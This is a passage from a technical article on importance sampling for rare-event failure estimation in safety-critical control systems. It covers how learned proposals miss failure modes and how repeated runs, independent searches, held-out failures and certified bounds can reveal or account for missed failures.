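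They also saw this in an experiment with two inputs and failure probabilities as low as $4 \times 10^{-24}$. The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian consistently underestimated the probabilities by about 50%, although the error estimated from its samples was below 5% in most cases. A splitting method underestimated them by 30 to 40%. The cross-entropy method with two Gaussians gave accurate estimates without a neural network.

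Neural proposals can mislead in the same way. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, trained flows on a target with eight separate modes in 16 dimensions. Flows that reached only two of the modes missed 78 to 87% of the target's mass, yet their effective sample size was 91 to 97% of the number of samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a convergence test based on the computed variance is unreliable at any tolerance, because it will probably indicate convergence by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however hard the problem is.

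### Capping the weights and finding the failures

A common safeguard is the defensive mixture described earlier. If the engineer draws 10% of the samples from the nominal distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

The left-hand corner remains almost as hard to find. About 1,000 of the 10,000 samples now come from the nominal distribution, and each has a 1.8-in-a-million chance of landing there. The chance that at least one does is 0.18%. In the other 99.8% of experiments, the engineer still reports half the true probability with an apparent error of about 4%. If a sample does land there, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to 0.001, which is 270 times too high.

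Capping the importance weights limits how much a rare sample can distort the estimate, but sampling from the nominal distribution is still a poor way to discover failures because they are rare under it.

A heavy-tailed distribution explores better. If the extra 10% comes from independent Cauchy distributions with scale 1, about ten samples land in the left-hand corner, because a Cauchy variable falls below −3 with a probability of 10%. Most of these samples are so far out that their nominal density is negligible, and the estimate is still imprecise, but the next round of training can start from them.

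| Source of 10,000 samples | Expected number in the left-hand corner | Largest possible weight there | True relative error | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian at $(3,3)$ | 0.000005 | no limit | 49,000% | 240 billion |
| 90% Gaussian, 10% nominal | 0.0018 | 10 | 1,200% | 140 million |
| 90% Gaussian, 10% Cauchy | 10 | 0.2 | 93% | 870,000 |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.018 | 1 | 520% | 27 million |

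The Cauchy distribution works much less well with many inputs. The chance that 100 independent Cauchy numbers all lie within 4 of zero is about 4 in 100 million, compared with 99% for standard Gaussian numbers. Nearly every exploratory sample therefore contains disturbances that would almost never occur. Helal and Elvira used Cauchy exploration with up to 300 inputs, but their benchmark has a single connected failure region, so the result is little evidence of whether the method can find separate modes.

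Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, apply the heavy tail only to a sample's distance from the origin and draw its direction from a separate distribution. This avoids making many entries extreme at once. They gradually lower the heavy-tailed share during training and report faster convergence and more accurate estimates than the same kind of cross-entropy method gives without the heavy tail. Their method also starts with 20 mixture components and removes redundant ones, which may account for part of the gain. A sample must still point in the right direction, and with 100 inputs almost all random directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one.

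### How a failure mode gets left out

A learned proposal often misses failures that were absent from its initial samples. *Adaptive Monte Carlo augmented with normalizing flows* (2021) reports that a flow trained on one mode, or region of high probability, is generally unsuited to discovering others. Learning one mode well can hinder exploration, because the flow keeps training on samples it produces there. When the initial samples included both modes of the test problem, the flow learned the correct proportions. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (Nicoli, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty in physics. Older samplers struggle to cross between modes while sampling, whereas with a flow this problem occurs during training.

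Even a mode that appears in the first batch can disappear when the method keeps only the samples nearest failure. Suppose a drone's height error $x$ is a standard Gaussian number in metres, and the drone fails if it drifts 4 metres too high or too low. Both failures are equally likely. By mistake, the engineer measures the remaining clearance above in metres and the clearance below in feet, so the performance function is

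$$f(x) = \min\big(4-x,\ 3.28\,(4+x)\big).$$

The failure region is correct, but a low drone now seems more than three times as far from failure as a high one with the same clearance. If the method keeps the best 10% of the first batch, only 0.8% of the kept samples are low. It keeps 100 samples from a batch of 1,000, and there is a 47% chance that none is low. The same can happen without a mistake in units whenever one performance function combines different kinds of failure, such as a stall and a ground collision.

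Wang and colleagues reduce this risk in their intersection tests by keeping earlier samples in the data set instead of training on the latest batch alone. But they still train only on stored samples below the current threshold, so a mode that approaches failure slowly can disappear from the training data as the threshold tightens.

A surrogate, a fast model that predicts which inputs fail, can make the proposal miss failures in regions that the surrogate wrongly marks as safe, as with the stand-in driver model in the Michigan tests. Running the real simulator on every sample corrects the surrogate's mistakes about those samples, but not about the inputs that the proposal avoids. Arief and colleagues warn that any classification error risks leaving out an important part of the failure region, with no sign in the results.

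Some methods start from known failures. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues build their ellipsoids around such points, and they caution that a small data set may not represent the whole failure region. If the known failures are independent draws from the failure distribution, a set of 20 has a 12% chance of missing a mode that holds 10% of the failure probability. Failures from accident reports or earlier searches are not independent draws, so the risk can be much higher. Extending the ellipsoid beyond the known points helps cover failures just outside them, but not a separate mode elsewhere.

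The last route is reusing a proposal after the tested system changes, which an engineer who has spent days training it will want to do. Suppose the first version of a controller fails only in the right-hand corner, with probability $1.82 \times 10^{-6}$, and the Gaussian at $(3,3)$ estimates this probability well. An update then makes the controller fail on the right only when both inputs reach 3.5, but introduces a new failure in the left-hand corner.

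The update raised the failure probability by 3%. With 10,000 runs, however, the old proposal gives an estimate near $5.4 \times 10^{-8}$ with an apparent error of 6%, and the engineer concludes that the update made the system 34 times safer. About 950 of the runs still fail, so the engineer sees no sign in the sample that the proposal is out of date.

An engineer can reuse the pre-trained flow of Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues when only the definition of failure changes. If the controller changes, the outcomes change too, and the flow then has an error that importance weights cannot correct.

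### Forward KL divergence and repulsion

The forward KL divergence penalizes such omissions heavily in theory, but training estimates it from samples. If 10,000 samples contain no failure in the left-hand corner, the estimated loss has no term for that corner, so lowering the density there does not increase the estimated loss. Gabrié therefore claims only that maximum-likelihood training, which minimizes the forward KL divergence, prevents mode collapse if the Markov chains that supply the data start in all the relevant modes.

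Gabrié describes two further precautions for modes that are known but rare. The first is to include samples from each mode in every training batch. The second is to fit a separate component to each mode and set a minimum for its share of the mixture. These precautions keep known failures in the proposal but do not find new ones.

Helal and Elvira's loss also contains a repulsion term. Their clearest test of separate failure modes has two standard Gaussian inputs, and failure means $|x_1x_2| \ge 10$. This gives four equally probable failure regions, one in each quadrant, with a total probability of $1.08 \times 10^{-5}$. In this test, using four components instead of two lowered the error from 49% to 2%.

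With two components and batches of 1,000, the error was still 38%. That would happen if, for example, 58% of the runs missed two regions and the others missed none.

The number of components matters less when the failure region is connected. On the four-petal function, the error was 9.0% with two components and 10.3% with four. The petals join into a ring with four bulges, so a flow can stretch one component across several bulges.

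The four-region test doesn't measure the effect of repulsion, because every experiment used the same repulsion strength. The repulsion term can keep components from duplicating each other, but it contains no information about where else the system fails. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each component and the mixture. For two equally weighted components, this divergence reaches its maximum of 0.216 once they no longer overlap. The term then stops pushing them apart, even if both cover parts of the same failure mode and another mode remains uncovered.

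An engineer who doesn't know how many failure modes exist can retrain the proposal with more components and see whether the estimate rises. A rise is informative because missed modes push the estimate down. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased, nonnegative estimate has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20 times the true value. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a valid 95% lower bound on the failure probability, whatever the proposal has missed, but no similar calculation gives an upper bound.

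Arief and colleagues estimated the failure probability of a simulated car that follows another vehicle for 60 seconds while 15 random accelerations disturb the vehicle ahead. The single-Gaussian cross-entropy method and the splitting method both gave stable estimates, but a mixture of 64 Gaussians gave higher ones, and it may also have missed failures. The researchers conclude that the first two methods' estimates were probably too low.

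### What repeated runs reveal

Repeating the training reveals missed failures only if the runs give different answers. With the single-Gaussian proposal, every run gives the same wrong answer. The published figures for REIN on Neal's funnel contradict each other, so they are not clear evidence of the same problem.

In the funnel test, a sample fails if it lands inside a ball, so the failure region is in one piece. The version with 51 inputs is difficult because the proposal must narrow 50 of them together as the last one falls. REIN's average estimate there was too low by a factor of 4.5, with a listed spread of 3.32% and a mean absolute log error of 6.05. Helal and Elvira interpret a small spread with a large log error as a sign that the method consistently explores the wrong part of the failure region.

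If all the estimates had been within a few percent of the average, the log error would have been 1.5. A different logarithm base does not explain the difference, because the log error would have been 0.66 in base 10, and the other methods' results fit the natural logarithm.

The figures are consistent if the spread is 3.32 as a ratio, or 332%. For example, 8 runs in 100 could have been too high by a factor of about 2.8, and the other 92 too low by a factor of about 670. The results with 31 inputs suggest the same explanation. Their average was $1.52 \times 10^{-5}$ against a true $1.87 \times 10^{-5}$, with a listed spread of 1.90% and a log error of 1.36. A spread of 1.90% around that average would give a log error of only 0.2, while a spread of 190% would give one of about 1.36.

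This reading of the units is a guess, as is the earlier suggestion that the error was computed within each run, and only the individual estimates could settle it. The answer affects whether repeating runs is a useful check on a flow. If REIN's runs differed by factors of hundreds, a few repetitions would reveal the problem. But if every run gave a value 4.5 times too low, repetition would only make an engineer more confident in it.

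### Independent searches

A search that doesn't use the trained proposal can find failures that the proposal missed. In the two-corner example, the search could draw a starting point from the nominal distribution and repeatedly move it in the direction that lowers the performance function. The point ends in the left-hand corner if $x_1$ starts below zero, which happens half the time. The probability that ten independent searches all miss that corner is about 0.1%.

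The engineer can then compute the importance weight $p/q$ at each failure found. The weight is 8,100 at $(-3, 3)$ and 0.00012 at $(3, 3)$, which shows that the proposal puts too little density in the left-hand corner. This check takes one density evaluation per failure with a flow, but is harder with a diffusion model.

Xu turned this idea into a check that also estimates how much of the target is missing. Many searches start from random points and climb to the nearest peak of the target density. The curvature at each peak gives a rough estimate of the mass around it, and the check compares these masses with the share of the sampler's own output near each peak. For a trained sampler with shares $q_j$ of modes that should have shares $p_j$, the missing mass is

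$$M = \sum_j \max(p_j - q_j,\ 0).$$

On two targets with 32 modes each, 256 searches estimated $M$ to within about 0.001, using 2.7% of the computation used to train the sampler. On the target with eight modes, the average error was 0.018 with 256 searches and 0.0001 with 1,024. The check also tests whether a larger search keeps finding new peaks. It classified 16 of 60 test configurations as reliable. Of those, 15 had an error of at most 0.01, and in the other one the search had found only four of the eight modes.

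If one search reaches a mode with probability $a$, then $R$ independent searches all miss it with probability $(1-a)^R$. Sixty searches miss a mode with $a = 0.05$ about 5% of the time, but they usually miss one with $a = 0.005$, even if it holds most of the failure probability. Xu also proves that no method can certify that nothing is missing if it uses only finitely many evaluations of the target at limited precision, because another peak could always lie far from every evaluated point.

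The tests used formulas whose first and second derivatives were available, but most driving simulators do not provide these derivatives. The density of the failure distribution also often peaks at the edge of the failure region and drops abruptly to zero there, so one would have to soften the boundary before running the check. The check's share of computation grows with the number of inputs. Xu estimates that it would take as much computation as training at roughly 700 to 1,000 inputs, and the F-16 problem has 1,200.

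Searches can also miss many modes when the landscape is rugged. For a cluster of 13 atoms with about 1,500 stable arrangements, 6,000 searches found fewer than 450 of them. At high temperatures, where several arrangements share the probability, the first 500 searches captured only 3 to 4% of the weight found by all 6,000.

Searches for system failures have a further weakness if they all follow the same performance function. In the drone example with mixed units, every search that starts near the middle heads upwards. Searches should therefore differ in their objectives as well as their starting points. For instance, one search could look for stalls and another for ground collisions.

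### Held-out failures

Another check uses failures that the proposal was not trained on. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) compares two ways to estimate the effective sample size of a flow. An estimate from samples of the target can detect modes that the flow has lost, whereas an estimate from the flow's own samples is insensitive to them. However, samples from the target may be very hard to obtain.

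For a failure probability, this means averaging $q^*/q$ over independently collected failures, which estimates $1+\chi^2$ directly. In the two-corner example, half of the held-out failures would come from the left-hand corner, where $q^*/q$ is in the billions, so a set of ten would reveal the omission with 99.9% probability. Smaller modes require a larger set. Thirty held-out failures have a 96% chance of including at least one from a mode with 10% of the failure probability, but only a 26% chance if the mode has 1%.

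Plain Monte Carlo is the safest source of held-out failures, since it does not depend on earlier searches. But thirty such failures give an estimate of the failure probability with a relative standard error of about 18%, so an engineer who can run enough simulations to collect them may not need the proposal. Collecting them is more useful when the proposal will be reused for many later estimates on the same system. Failures from another adaptive method take fewer runs to collect, but that method may have missed the same failure mode as the proposal.

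Wang and colleagues tested their intersection model on held-out failures. For vehicles from the south, about 200 of the 1,028 failures had no generated sample nearby. Wang and colleagues attribute the missed trajectories with unusual sideways motion to rare, abnormal steering after a collision. This steering came after the failure, so it may not indicate a separate cause of collisions. However, they describe only a few such trajectories, so most of the 200 need another explanation.

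### Bounds that allow for missed failures

The remedies so far can reveal failures that the proposal missed, but they cannot guarantee that it missed none. That guarantee requires either an assumption about the shape of the failure region or enough nominal runs.

Arief and colleagues assume that making every input more extreme never turns a failure into a success, so if a run is safe, all less extreme inputs are safe too. Their method trains a neural classifier and adjusts its threshold until every input it marks as safe is no more extreme than a run known to be safe. It treats all other inputs as possible failures and samples this enlarged region with a mixture of Gaussians, which gives an upper bound on the failure probability. In their two-input experiment the bound held, although the training samples came from the single-Gaussian method that had missed half the failures.

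The assumption is plausible for a lead vehicle that brakes harder and harder, but less plausible for a long series of sensor errors, because later errors can cancel earlier ones. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) lists weaker assumptions as future work.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* needs no assumption about shape. The method learns a set of starting states that seem likely to fail, draws a share $\alpha$ of its samples from that set, and draws the rest from the nominal distribution. No weight can then exceed $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. Let $\bar Z$ be the weighted estimate from $N$ runs and $V$ the variance of the weighted outcomes. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

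$$P \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}.$$

The bound holds even if the learned set is wrong. In a test on a simulated quadrotor, where failure meant leaving a permitted range of heights, the learned set omitted some failures. With $\alpha = 0.15$, $\beta = 10^{-6}$ and a million runs, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from the standard method for plain Monte Carlo. The true probability was about 0.0137.

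Those failures are common, occurring in more than one in a hundred runs. For rare failures, the last term of the formula dominates. With the same settings, that term equals $4 \times 10^{-5}$, so no lower failure probability could be certified even with a perfect learned set. A million plain runs without a failure would give a bound of $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ at the same confidence.

The bound is even looser for the two-corner example with 10% nominal samples. With 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, its last term alone is 0.0086, about 2,400 times the true failure probability. This bound is too high to be useful, but it is valid, unlike the 4% error computed from the same samples. Only about 1,000 of those runs are nominal. If none of them produces a new failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that unseen failures have a total probability of at most 0.003.
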